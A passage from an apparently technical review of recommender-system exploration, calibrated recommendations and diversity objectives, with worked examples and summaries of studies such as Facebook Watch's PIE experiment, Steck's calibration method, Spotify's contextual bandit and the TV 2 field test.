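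One or two random films may still do some harm, even though the study found no significant effect. If the participants were spread evenly over the six conditions, each condition had about 100 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Each participant also chose only once, and someone who found two random films in every list for a year might mind more. Still, the study tested up to two random films in a list of five, so it is fairly reassuring about a service that reserves only one place in 20 for exploration.

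Many systems mix exploratory items into their recommendations without telling users. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, compared this with open labeling. Each of 94 crowd workers picked a film twice, once with each interface. One interface had two panels in which 40% of the films were random but not labeled as such. The other had one panel of recommendations and one headed "Random movies". People read about, shortlisted or chose an average of 1.71 random films with the labels and 0.97 without them. Their reactions to ordinary recommendations barely changed, and their overall satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 3.30 with the labels and 3.01 without.

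Labels may not be the only reason satisfaction was higher, because the labeled interface also removed the random films from the main panel, which could have raised satisfaction by itself. If the panels were equally large, random films made up half of the display with labels and 40% without, which would explain some but not all of the extra reactions. Kim had no condition without exploration, so the experiment cannot show what exploration costs. The analysis also left out people who were unhappy with their final choice, and exploration may have served them worst.

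Labeling a panel as random makes the data easier to interpret, because someone who opens a film from it isn't relying on the system's recommendation. But some people will never look at the panel, and the system has to treat their lack of clicks as missing data.

Tolerance also differs between people. Sun, Akella and colleagues interviewed 17 active users of the film recommender MovieLens for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023). Twelve of the 16 who answered had felt at some point that their recommendations were too narrow. But six of the ten with a clear attitude to this were neutral, and thought that narrow and broad recommendations could be useful in different situations. In a field experiment, the researchers then gave some users a row of broader recommendations, and others the same row with a slider for how varied it should be. The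 degree of control over exploration helped to predict satisfaction.

If listeners can set their own level of exploration with a slider, more of it goes to people who want it, and fewer recommendations are unwelcome. But a dance listener who has never heard choral music has no particular reason to move the slider. A service that explored only with listeners who opted in would miss many such people, so a slider works better if everyone also gets a small minimum amount of exploration.

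### Why ordinary tests mostly measure the cost

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random treatment group gets the new version and a control group keeps the old one. This works badly for exploration. Suppose exploration lowers recommendation quality by c for each user who sees it, and the resulting data raise quality for everyone by b. If one model learns from both groups and serves both, quality changes by b − c in the treatment group and by b in the control group, so the measured difference is −c, however large b is.

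The shared catalog causes the same problem. Once exploration has found an audience for a new choral recording, the system can recommend it to the control group too.

A platform can avoid this problem by splitting both its users and its catalog. For example, it could assign 5% of users and a random 5% of items to the version with exploration, and another 5% of each to the version without. Users see only the items in their own part, and each part's model learns only from that part's users. Equal percentages keep the ratio of users to items the same as on the full platform. After some weeks, the platform counts how many items in each part have found an audience.

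This design measures how exploration benefits items better than how it benefits users with unusual tastes. A genre with 40 recordings would have only two, on average, in 5% of the catalog, so people who love it would find little. An item can also gain a large audience without the system learning anything about minorities. Bandits, including neural linear ones, have the same limitation if their uncertainty depends mainly on how much data an item has. They will try new and unpopular items on whichever users happen to arrive, and will explore no more for a user with unusual tastes than for anyone else.

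### Separating the cost from the return on a live platform

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the two sides separately on Facebook Watch, a video service with more than a billion monthly viewers. Their system explores creators instead of single videos, because there are far fewer of them. It works in three steps:

1. It builds a network that links users to the creators they have watched, and follows random paths through it to find creators several links away from what a user already watches. It removes creators the user has interacted with before, as well as low-quality ones.
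2. Thompson sampling picks one of the remaining creators. The system keeps separate counts of successes and failures for each user and creator.
3. A final step inserts that creator's videos into the feed, so that they make up about 6% of what the user sees.

Mahajan and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with four groups of users. Two groups saw exploratory videos and two did not. Within each pair, one group's model had trained on exploration data and the other's had not. The researchers kept the two training sets the same size to test whether exploration data are better, not just more plentiful. The table compares the other three groups with the one that had neither exploratory videos nor a model trained on exploration data.

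| Exploratory videos in the feed | Exploration data in training | Engagement | Strong connections to creators | New strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Yes | Yes | no significant change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

A strong connection means a user has engaged with a creator at least a set number of times within a set period. It counts as new if the user had not engaged with that creator for some time beforehand. Meta keeps the exact thresholds secret.

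The first row shows how much the exploratory displays reduced engagement. If 6% of displays reduce engagement by 0.53%, each exploratory video was about 9% less engaging than the one it replaced. This is a much smaller loss than in the music example, where a choral work loses half of a typical user's likes, probably because the system explores near what people already watch. The second row shows the benefit of the data, which went to people who saw no exploratory videos. Adding the two effects would leave a net loss of 0.25%, and the measured net effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

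Giving users both the videos and the retrained model increased strong connections far more than the separate effects would suggest. This fits the feedback loop described earlier, in which reactions change what people see only after retraining. Exploring without retraining therefore has most of the downsides for a platform but little of the benefit.

The evidence that the system discovered unfamiliar interests is weaker. New strong connections rose by only 0.85%, so most of the additional connections were with creators users had already engaged with fairly recently. Users may have first seen some of those creators through exploration earlier in the test.

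The design's quality filter is bad for rare tastes because it removes creators who get low overall engagement from the users who see them during exploration. If 5% of the music service's users prefer choral works, users as a whole like them only 22% of the time, compared with 40% for dance, so a choral channel would look like a weak creator. A filter that removed only creators who did badly with every group of users would avoid this, although it would need more data.

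### Rewarding a system for discoveries

A user may also enjoy finding something new before any model has learned from it. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that research has neglected this benefit by treating exploration only as a way to collect data. They modified a reinforcement learning recommender, which gives each item a probability of appearing and adjusts these probabilities during training to increase the total reward from each user over time.

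Their first method adds a bonus to the training objective:

α × H, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of showing item a, and H is the entropy, which is highest when every item is equally likely. A larger α pushes the system towards showing everything equally often. This makes it more likely to show choral works, but also items nobody wants.

The second method multiplies the reward by a constant c, greater than 1, when a user enjoys an item on a topic unlike anything they have enjoyed before. An unfamiliar item that the user ignores still earns zero, whereas adding a fixed bonus would reward any unfamiliar item, including bad ones. The third method marks these discoveries in the user's history so that the model can adapt its next recommendations to them.

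The rarer the taste, the larger the multiplier c must be. In the music example, an untried choral work has an average reward of 0.22 and a dance track 0.40. If only the immediate reward counts, and nothing in the users' histories distinguishes the 5%, the choral work becomes the better choice when c exceeds 0.40/0.22, or about 1.8. A smaller c leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus also ends once a user likes a choral work, because choral music is then no longer new to that user. One like is weak evidence that the user prefers choral music to dance, since typical users will like one choral work in five. To keep a discovery, the system needs something like the third method.

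Chen and colleagues tested their methods live on a platform with billions of users and measured long-term effects by the rate at which casual users became core users. They link increases in this rate to serendipity, meaning recommendations that are both surprising and relevant. This supports the idea that exploration can benefit users directly. But the link is a correlation, and a popular genre that is new to a user can be just as serendipitous as a rare one.

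### When exploration breaks even

Overall engagement doesn't show how unevenly losses and gains can fall across users. Suppose the music service has 1,000 users, of whom 50 prefer choral music and 950 are typical. The prior for choral music is 20% with the weight of 50 observations, so the system tries 50 choral works on everyone. Each typical user loses 50 × 0.2 = 10 likes, so together they lose 9,500. The 50 minority users together gain 50 × 0.2 = 10 likes in each round they hear choral music instead of dance. The service as a whole breaks even after 950 rounds, including the 50 trial rounds.

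In general, the number of rounds is

m × [(1 − q) / q] × (loss / gain)

where m is the number of trial displays per user and q is the minority's share of users. The loss is what a typical user gives up per trial display, and the gain is what a minority user gets per round. For a minority of 2%, the result is 2,450 rounds. For a weaker preference, such as a 45% chance of liking choral works, the trial takes 200 displays and the gain is only 0.05 per round. With a minority of 5%, break-even then takes 15,200 rounds.

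On a short-video service that shows a user 400 videos a day, 950 rounds take less than three days and 15,200 take 38 days. For someone who picks one film a week, even 950 rounds take 18 years. This kind of exploration therefore makes sense for short videos and music, but hardly for films, unless each choice reveals more than a like or dislike.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because 50 displays are enough for only about half of the minority users. If the system stops exploring at that point and goes back to showing dance to the other half, break-even moves to about round 1,850.

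The service can save a lot by ending the trial early for people who show no interest. The table assumes that the trial comes first and that everyone who completes it and prefers choral music goes on to hear it.

| Rule for the trial | Likes lost by the 950 typical users | Minority users who complete the trial | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 choral works for everyone | 9,500 | 50 of 50 | round 950 |
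| Stop after 10 works with fewer than 4 likes | about 2,820 | 47 of 50 | about round 300 |
| Stop also after 5 works with fewer than 2 likes | about 1,920 | 44 of 50 | about round 215 |

Under the second rule, 88% of typical users leave the trial after ten works, but only 5% of minority users do. The minority users removed early are mainly those with weaker preferences. Of those who like choral works 45% of the time, the second rule removes 27% and the third 36%. Ending trials early therefore favors strong minority preferences over mild ones. This is probably acceptable, since people with mild preferences lose the least when the system misses their preference.

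When the service as a whole breaks even, some users are still behind. If every user gets 50 trial displays, each typical user is down 10 likes at round 950 and never recovers them, while each minority user is up 190. Whether that is fair is a separate question from whether the total is positive, though a loss of 10 likes out of roughly 380 is small for a typical user.

When exploration looks for a user's lesser interests, by contrast, the same person loses likes during the search and gains them afterwards. Suppose a user tries ten works in each of 20 genres and enjoys only one of those genres more than dance, and only on 5% of occasions. The user loses 19 × 10 × 0.2 = 38 likes on the other 19 genres. The new interest adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 likes per round, so the user recovers the loss after about 3,800 rounds. That is under ten days of short videos, but much too long for someone who plays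 a few songs each evening and might leave the service within a year.

### When the majority's data harm a minority

The majority's data can harm the minority as well as fail to help it. In the earlier example of travelers with two routes, the majority's presence can send minority travelers over the worse route. In the original version by Raghavan and colleagues, the routes are two bridges, the minority makes up 5% of travelers, and only 5% of the minority can choose between the bridges.

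The harm is very small, however. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference in reward between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of trips. With a million trips, the difference is 0.001, and about 2,500 travelers have a choice. Even if the system sends all of them over the worse bridge, they lose about 2.5 units of reward in total.

The tiny difference also prevents any algorithm from solving the problem. The other 47,500 minority travelers all have to use the less familiar bridge, and the estimate of its success rate from their trips has a standard error of about 0.0023, more than twice the difference the system would need to detect. The example proves that more data can make a minority worse off, but it gives little reason to keep a majority's data out of a real recommender. A prior that is wrong about the minority does far more damage, as the music example shows.

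The variation in contexts that nearly removes this harm can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Raghavan and colleagues assume that the features of every option vary randomly with standard deviation ρ, and that reward is a weighted sum of these features. Under these assumptions, a greedy system that updates in large enough batches does almost as well as any bandit algorithm.

This is because reactions to some options can stand in for reactions to others. If an option's features lie halfway between those of two options the system has shown, the average of the two reactions, with some added noise, is as good as a reaction to the option itself. With enough variation, the system can work out the weight of every feature from whatever options it shows. But the batches have to grow in proportion to 1/ρ², so if ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, they have to be 100 times as large.

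Suppose one feature in the music example is the amount of choral singing in a track. Some dance tracks contain samples of a choir, so the feature varies even if the system never plays a choral work. If everyone responded to choirs in the same way, the system could learn the appeal of choirs from dance tracks alone.

The model estimates a single weight for everybody, and the 950 typical users mostly determine it. More varied tracks would make this average more precise without revealing the 50 people who differ from it. If each user instead has a separate weight for choral singing, the system can learn it only from that user's own reactions. It also has to assume that someone who enjoys a choir sample in a dance track will enjoy an hour of sacred music.

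Varied data can replace exploration for tastes that are close to what the system already shows a user. It helps least when the usual recommendations include nothing like what the user would prefer, which is when exploration is most needed. The theory also assumes small continuous variations in every feature, but a genre label is either present or absent.

### Dividing the cost by bargaining

When several groups benefit from the same information, someone has to decide which of them explores. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* shows that minimizing total regret can divide the exploration very unevenly. In its simplest example, groups A and B can both try one option that turns out to be bad for everyone. Each group also has a good option of its own, and B's is better than A's. Showing the bad option to a member of A therefore adds less regret than showing it to a member of B, so minimizing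 total regret makes A do all the exploring. B gets the information without exploring, and A ends up no better off than if B did not exist.

More generally, when groups have access to different options and one group's best option is worse than every other group's best option, that group gains nothing from sharing data under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret.

The proposed alternative uses the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived in 1950 from four conditions for a fair agreement. A group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret when the groups share data. The solution maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these gains. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no group can end up with no gain. Shifting exploration from one group to another is an improvement if the first group's gain rises by a larger percentage than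 the second group's falls.

With average rewards of 0 for the bad option, 0.5 for A's good option and 0.7 for B's, the formulas give these long-run regrets, in multiples of ln T:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Under bargaining, B does about a quarter of the exploring, and total regret is 10% above the minimum in the long run. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, it was 4.7% above the minimum.

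The algorithm for this is a modified upper confidence bound rule. It continually estimates how the displays of each inferior option should be divided among the groups. When a user arrives, it looks for an available option that currently has the highest index for at least one group and that the user's own group has seen less often than its share requires. It shows the user that option if there is one, and otherwise the option with the best average so far.

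The fraction of the total gain from sharing that is lost to fairness depends heavily on which groups can use which options. In the paper's randomly generated problems, the median loss was between 1.5% and 7.3%. In problems built so that one group could use every option and each other group only two, it was between 33% and 52%.

The paper's main case study uses records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies greatly from person to person. When the calculation minimized total regret, three racial groups gained 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 from sharing data. Under bargaining they gained 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6. The smallest gain more than tripled, while the total fell by only 0.8%. With two age groups, bargaining also made the gains more equal but reduced the total by about 6%. These are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, so they provide little information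 about the first few hundred patients, who may matter most in a trial.

Bargaining is hard to apply to hidden tastes because the system has to know which group each user belongs to. In the music example, it explores to find the 50 people who prefer choral music, so it doesn't know in advance who they are. Typical users also gain nothing from finding them, so if choral music were the only thing to explore, they would have no reason to agree to any trial.

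The prospects improve when the service explores many genres. Suppose there are 20 rare genres, each the favorite of a different 5% of users, and the system stops a trial after ten works if they get fewer than four likes. Each user then loses about three likes in each of the 19 genres that don't suit them, or about 56 in all. The genre that does suit them makes up for this loss in about 280 rounds. Every user loses likes in trials that help others, but also discovers a favorite genre. If there were only ten such genres, half of the users would still prefer dance, and each of them would lose about 30 likes and get nothing in return.

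## Calibrated recommendation: giving each interest its share of the list

Recommenders explore to find interests they have no record of, but they also leave out interests that are plainly visible in a user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. Suppose the system knows only these proportions and has to predict the genre of each film the user watches next. If it always predicts romance, it will be right for 70% of the films, compared with only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% if it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. A system that maximizes accuracy will therefore recommend only romance.

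Information about individual films doesn't necessarily change this. In the MovieLens ratings, someone who has chosen a genre is only about 2.1 times as likely to play its top film as its tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to want romance as action, so they are more likely to play even the tenth romance film than the top action film. On these figures, a second genre needs about 32% of a user's viewing to get one place in the top ten.

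### Steck's method

The target distribution for a user's list gives each genre the share it has in the user's history:

p(g|u) = Σ wᵢ p(g|i) / Σ wᵢ

where the sums run over the films i that user u has played. p(g|i) is the extent to which film i belongs to genre g, so a film with two genres counts half towards each. The weight wᵢ can give recent films more influence. The realized distribution, q(g|u), is the same average over the films in the recommended list, with weights that can depend on their position.

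Steck measures the gap between the two, or miscalibration, by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p(g|u) × ln[p(g|u) / q̃(g|u)], where q̃ = (1 − α)q + αp

If a list contained no action films, q would be zero for action and the measure would be infinite. Mixing in a little of the target, with α = 0.01, prevents this. For the user with a 70:30 history, lists of ten films have these values:

| Romance and action films in the list | Miscalibration |
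|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.134 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.149 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.0275 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |

Adding the first action film removes 87% of the miscalibration. However, the miscalibration value for a list that is missing a genre depends heavily on α. With α at 0.001, the first value in the table would be 1.82.

To build a list, Steck looks for the set of films with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × C

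where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on calibration. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the method re-ranks the output of an ordinary recommender one place at a time:

1. It starts with an empty list and a shortlist of films that the recommender has scored.
2. It calculates what the objective would be if it added each remaining film to the list.
3. It adds the film with the highest result and repeats the second step until the list is full.

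Suppose every romance film has a predicted score of 0.8 and every action film 0.7. With λ at 0.2, the procedure puts one action film in the list, in second place. With λ at 0.5, it puts action films in second and ninth place. With λ at 0.99, it puts them in second, fifth and ninth place, which matches the target.

### What calibration costs in accuracy

Steck tested the method on about 10 million film plays by 140,000 MovieLens users, counting each rating of four stars or more as a play. The baseline was a matrix factorization model tuned for accuracy. Recall is the share of plays held back for testing that appear in the recommended list.

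| λ | Recall, 10 films | Miscalibration, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Miscalibration, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

For a list of ten, setting λ to 0.2 removes almost a third of the miscalibration with no measurable loss of recall. At 0.5, miscalibration falls by 60% and recall by 5%. Higher values reduce recall much more, by over half at 0.99. A list of 50 has room for both accuracy and calibration, so setting λ to 0.95 removes 80% of its miscalibration and reduces recall by only 2%.

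Steck also looked at the tenth of users with the worst-calibrated lists. Documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched but were almost absent from their top 50 recommendations. Re-ranking with λ at 0.99 brought the documentaries back, along with musicals and westerns, mostly in place of dramas.

Recall may exaggerate how much calibration worsens recommendations, because the feedback loop also affects the test data. If the list includes a western that the user would have enjoyed but never came across, the test counts it as a mistake.

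The effect on precision, the share of recommended items that users turned out to like, also depends on how the system defines an interest. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, replaced genres with subprofiles, groups of items in a user's history that tend to appeal to the same people. They tested both versions on MovieLens and on the listening histories of about 376,000 people. Calibrating by genre reduced precision, and the loss was large when λ was high. Calibrating by subprofile reduced precision on MovieLens only when λ was 0.7 or more, and on the music data precision was above the baseline at every setting.

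Subprofiles could protect a taste that has no category of its own, which minimum display probabilities cannot do. But the method finds subprofiles by comparing which users like which items, and there is very little data to compare for recordings that hardly anyone has played.

### How small an interest can be

*Calibrated Recommendations* (da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, reports that most studies use Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice of measure affects how large a lesser interest must be to get a place on the list. Suppose a user has one main interest and one lesser interest, and the system fills ten places considering only calibration. With Kullback–Leibler divergence and α at 0.01, the lesser interest gets a place if it makes up at least 1.6% of the user's history. It needs 2.6% with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares, and 5%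 with total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares.

Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes errors in small shares much more heavily than equal errors in large ones. Showing a 2% interest only 1% of the time counts about 20 times as much as showing a 50% interest 49% of the time. Total variation counts the two errors equally. The survey describes a benchmark of 57 measures in which four little-known ones consistently did best on film data, but overall performance doesn't show which measure best protects the smallest interests.

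An interest also has to appear where people will see it. Under the same assumptions, the procedure that fills one place at a time puts a 5% interest in fourth place but a 2% interest only in ninth. If attention is proportional to 1 divided by the rank, three action films get 28% of the user's attention in second, fifth and ninth place, but only 11% in the last three places. Both lists count as perfectly calibrated if every place has the same weight. Steck suggests using a small λ at the top of a list and a larger one further down. This preserves accuracy, but it puts the smaller interests where people are least likely to look.

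Steck proved that adding one film at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value of a closely related objective. In *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024) point out that this proof works only if users pay equal attention to every position in the list. They replace Kullback–Leibler divergence with a measure of overlap based on the Hellinger distance. When each item belongs to a single genre, their procedure achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible overlap, even if attention declines down the list. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary lists may come much closer to the optimum.

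A more practical limit is the length of the shortlist. Re-ranking can only rearrange the items the recommender has already selected, which are its top 100 in most of the surveyed papers. If the best choral recording ranks 400th for a dance listener, no value of λ will bring it into the list. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) re-ranked music in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* and found in preliminary tests that they needed 5,000 candidates to have enough obscure songs to choose from. A service could instead take the top few items from every category, which would guarantee at least one candidate for each of a user's interests.

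### Interests missing from the history

Calibration's main limitation is that it protects only the interests a user has already shown. A perfectly calibrated list for someone who has played only dance music contains no other genre. An ordinary recommender might include a few folk songs because other dance listeners like them, but calibration would remove them because they depart from the target. The survey lists this loss of variety for users with a single interest as a known drawback, along with the lack of a clear target for new users.

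A user's history also depends on what the system showed before. Suppose a listener likes 40% of dance tracks and 20% of choral works, and choral works make up 20% of the listener's past likes. A calibrated list of ten contains two choral works, which receive 0.4 likes on average, and eight dance tracks, which receive 3.2. If the service recalculates the target from these new likes, the choral share falls to 11%, enough for one place in the next list. That list, with one choral work and nine dance tracks, lowers the share to 5%, although the listener's tastes have not changed.

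In this example, the decline stops when choral music has one place in ten, because 5% is above the 1.6% threshold. But each choral work has an 80% chance of getting no like, so the chance that choral music gets no likes in ten lists in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the history covers only those ten lists, choral music disappears from the target. A system can avoid this drift by dividing the likes for each genre by the number of times it showed that genre. The target for choral music then stays at about 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%.

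Steck recognized that calibration can keep people within their past interests, and proposed an extended target:

p̄(g|u) = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g|u)

Here p₀ is a prior that gives every genre a positive share, and β is its weight. Steck suggests setting p₀ to either equal shares for all genres or the average shares across all users.

The population average is a poor prior for rare tastes. Suppose choral music makes up 1% of all listening and β is 0.1. The target for someone who has played only dance music then gives choral music 0.1%, or one place in a thousand, and most of the places for unfamiliar music go to genres that are already popular. For someone whose listening is 60% choral, the same prior lowers the target to 54%, or to about 31% if β is 0.5. This is the shrinkage towards the majority described earlier, and it weakens a preference the system had already detected. If earlier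 versions of the system rarely showed choral music, its population average will also be too low.

Equal shares are better, but they don't guarantee that an unfamiliar genre will be shown either. With 20 genres and β at 0.1, each unfamiliar genre has a target of 0.5%. In a list of ten, this is too small for any of them to appear, even if the system considers only calibration. β has to reach about 0.25 before one does. At that point, all 19 unfamiliar genres are equally good for calibration, so the system always picks the one with the highest predicted score. In a list of 50, a β of 0.1 is enough, but the first unfamiliar genre appears only in 28th place.

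The extended target therefore works better with some randomness. If the system reserves one place in ten and picks its genre at random, as epsilon-greedy would, each of the 20 genres gets 0.5% of all places over time. Calibration can fill the other nine places with the user's known interests.

Kaya and Bridge tested the extended target with the population average as the prior. Variety increased slightly, but precision and calibration to the user's history got worse. They concluded that the simpler version was better. Some loss of calibration is unavoidable, since the extended target deliberately departs from the history. Their test also used existing logs, so it could not measure what a service learns when a user reacts to an unfamiliar genre.

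### Changing tastes and learned targets

A long history can include interests that the user no longer has. In *Beyond Static Calibration*, Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who read spy thrillers for seven years, then historical novels for one year and science fiction for the last two. If this reader finished the same number of books each year, calibrating to the whole history would fill 70% of the list with thrillers.

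Lin and colleagues trained recommenders on histories of different lengths. For short videos, training on the last five days gave the best-calibrated lists and the highest accuracy. For books, calibration was best with the last three and a half years, but accuracy kept improving as they added older data. The samples were small (1,411 video users and 865 readers), and everyone in them was very active.

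A short window can miss a regular but infrequent interest. For the listener who plays dance music all week and choral works on Sunday morning, the five days before Sunday contain no choral music, so the system would leave it out just when the listener wants it. With a longer window, the system would include choral music on Sunday but would also recommend it on Tuesday.

Spotify's solution is to learn the target from the user's situation. Its home page consists of shelves of music, podcasts and audiobooks, and most of Spotify's historical data comes from music. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses how to divide the page between music and podcasts. A neural network uses past listening, the device, the time of day and the day of the week to estimate the chance that the user will play something under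 each possible division. The system picks the division with the highest estimate and builds the page with Steck's objective.

In 1.5% of cases, it explores by drawing a division at random. Feijer and colleagues tried drawing every division with equal probability, but got better results by concentrating on divisions close to the user's history. People responded badly to pages too far from their usual habits. The drawback, as with other exploration near known tastes, is that someone who has never played a podcast is less likely to see a page full of them.

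In a live test, Spotify compared this system with Steck's method, using targets based on the last 90 days. The share of displayed podcast shelves that led to a stream rose by 36.6%, and the share for all shelves by 3.93%. Total listening time rose by 1.28%. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. Feijer and colleagues give no margins of error. The podcast figure is also hard to interpret by itself, because it would rise if the system stopped showing podcasts to people who seemed unlikely to play them, some of whom might be undetected podcast listeners.

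The bandit is rewarded for short-term engagement, receiving 1 if the user plays anything on the page and 0 otherwise. This leaves more room for minor interests than predicting one film at a time. Suppose the user with the 70:30 history wants romance on 70% of visits and action on the rest, and each film of the right genre has a 30% chance of appealing. A page of ten romance films would succeed on 68% of visits, whereas one with six romance and four action films would succeed on 85%. But an interest that accounts for less than about 4% of visits would get no place on the page. The reward is also the same whether the user enjoys one song or discovers a favorite podcast. Feijer and colleagues plan to add longer-term satisfaction to the reward.

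### Tests with real users

Most tests with people have calibrated recommendations by popularity instead of genre. The method divides a catalog into popular, less popular and obscure items, and gives each group the same share of the recommendations as it has in the user's history. People with unusual tastes are the most likely to benefit. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that two common algorithms recommended only popular films, even to the users with the most obscure tastes. *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Kowald, Mayr and colleagues, 2023) found that users with little interest in popular items got the least accurate and worst calibrated recommendations. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), the ordinary recommender was well calibrated on one dataset but still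 recommended items from too narrow a range of popularity on three others.

The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested popularity calibration on its streaming service between December 2022 and March 2023 (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*). Half of the service's users saw the usual film recommendations, and the other half saw a re-ranked version with λ set to 0.9.

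The standard settings from the research literature failed in preliminary tests. The researchers first re-ranked ten films, but most of the changes were near the end of the row, and too few people scrolled far enough to see them. They therefore re-ranked only the first five. They had also counted the top 20% of films as popular, as is usual. By this definition, almost everyone was a fan of popular films, and fewer than 30% of users got a different list. The main test had three phases:

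| Version of calibration | Change in click-through rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of films count as popular | +1.25% | 0.06 |
| Top 2.5% of films count as popular | −4.18% | 0.05 |
| Obscure films chosen at random | +2.25% | 0.02 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, leaving only the third result significant at the 5% level. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that mild calibration does not greatly reduce clicks, but not that it increases them. The loss in the second phase is a reason not to calibrate too strongly.

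The third phase complicates the case for calibration, because users clicked slightly more even though the system ignored the predicted relevance of the obscure films it added. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that users were curious about films they had not seen before. If so, novelty may also explain some of the gain in the first phase, and that part of the gain could fade as the new films become familiar.

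In the first phase, the group with calibrated lists watched 2,884 different films, compared with 2,545 in the other group. But the calibrated lists contained only 2,682 different films, so these users must have found some of the films they watched elsewhere on the service. The count doesn't show which films they found through calibration. Popularity is also a crude description of taste, since someone who loves obscure westerns gets a larger number of obscure films, which may be documentaries.

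User studies have mostly found that people accept calibrated lists. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) asked 500 people to rate at least seven films and then choose one to watch from a list. Some lists used Steck's method to include more of the less popular or low-budget films. People chose these films roughly in proportion to how many the system had added, and did not rate the recommendations as worse. They considered the lists fairer only when a message explained what the system was doing.

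Ungruh and colleagues had 40 Spotify users choose from three lists of 25 songs. One was an ordinary list, one was calibrated to the popularity of the songs the user normally played, with λ at 0.99, and one reserved places for obscure songs regardless of the user's tastes. Satisfaction did not fall significantly with either altered list. The reserved places made the music less familiar, which gave people a greater sense of discovery, and this could raise satisfaction. However, a study in which 40 people each try every list can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so a moderate loss of satisfaction could have gone unnoticed.

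Da Silva and Jannach describe two other studies. In one, 32 people rated recipes based on the contents of a shopping cart. They clearly preferred calibrated suggestions to ones that were merely similar to the cart's contents, and slightly preferred them to a list designed for variety. In the other, 56 people judged five lists of music, and they generally noticed when a list's popularity did not match their own habits. The music study asked a different question from the study by Alves and colleagues, which may explain why it seems to conflict with their finding that people need an explanation. People may notice that a list is too mainstream for them without thinking of it as unfair.

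These four are the only user studies among the survey's 53 papers, and the TV 2 experiment is the only field test. In 88% of the papers, researchers evaluated calibration only on existing data. The survey covers publications up to May 2025, before Spotify's results came out, and it leaves out preprints. Most papers also report averages over all users, which can hide that some people's recommendations get worse. None of the four user studies followed people long enough to find out whether a lesser interest survives several rounds of retraining. To test this, a service could keep genre calibration on for a random group of users for several months, then compare how often they and a control group still play the genres that made up less than 5% of their listening at the start.

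## Diversity objectives for lists and for tastes that change

Calibration follows a user's history, so it adds no other genres to the list of someone who has only played one. A diversity objective instead makes variety part of what the system optimizes. A common measure of variety within a list is the average distance between pairs of items, where distance is 1 minus similarity. Systems compute similarity from category labels or from embeddings, the rows of numbers a model uses to represent each item. But a varied list can still omit things its user would like, and diversity objectives differ in how well they prevent this.

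### Four ways to reward variety

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced maximal marginal relevance in 1998 for search results and text summaries. It fills a list one place at a time, each time adding the item with the highest value of

λ × predicted score − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any item already in the list

Here a lower λ means more variety.

Suppose a user wants a comedy on 80% of visits and an action film on 20%, and likes half of the films of whichever kind they want. A comedy then has a predicted score of 0.4 and an action film 0.1. The catalog also contains horror films, which score 0 because the user has never wanted one. Two films of the same genre have a similarity of 0.8, a comedy and an action film 0.6, an action and a horror film 0.3, and a comedy and a horror film 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the list is a comedy, a horror film and then eight more comedies. After the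 first comedy, an action film always has a lower value than another comedy (−0.25 against −0.20), because its score is low and it is fairly similar to the comedies already in the list. Action films appear only if λ is below 0.4, and a horror film still comes before them.

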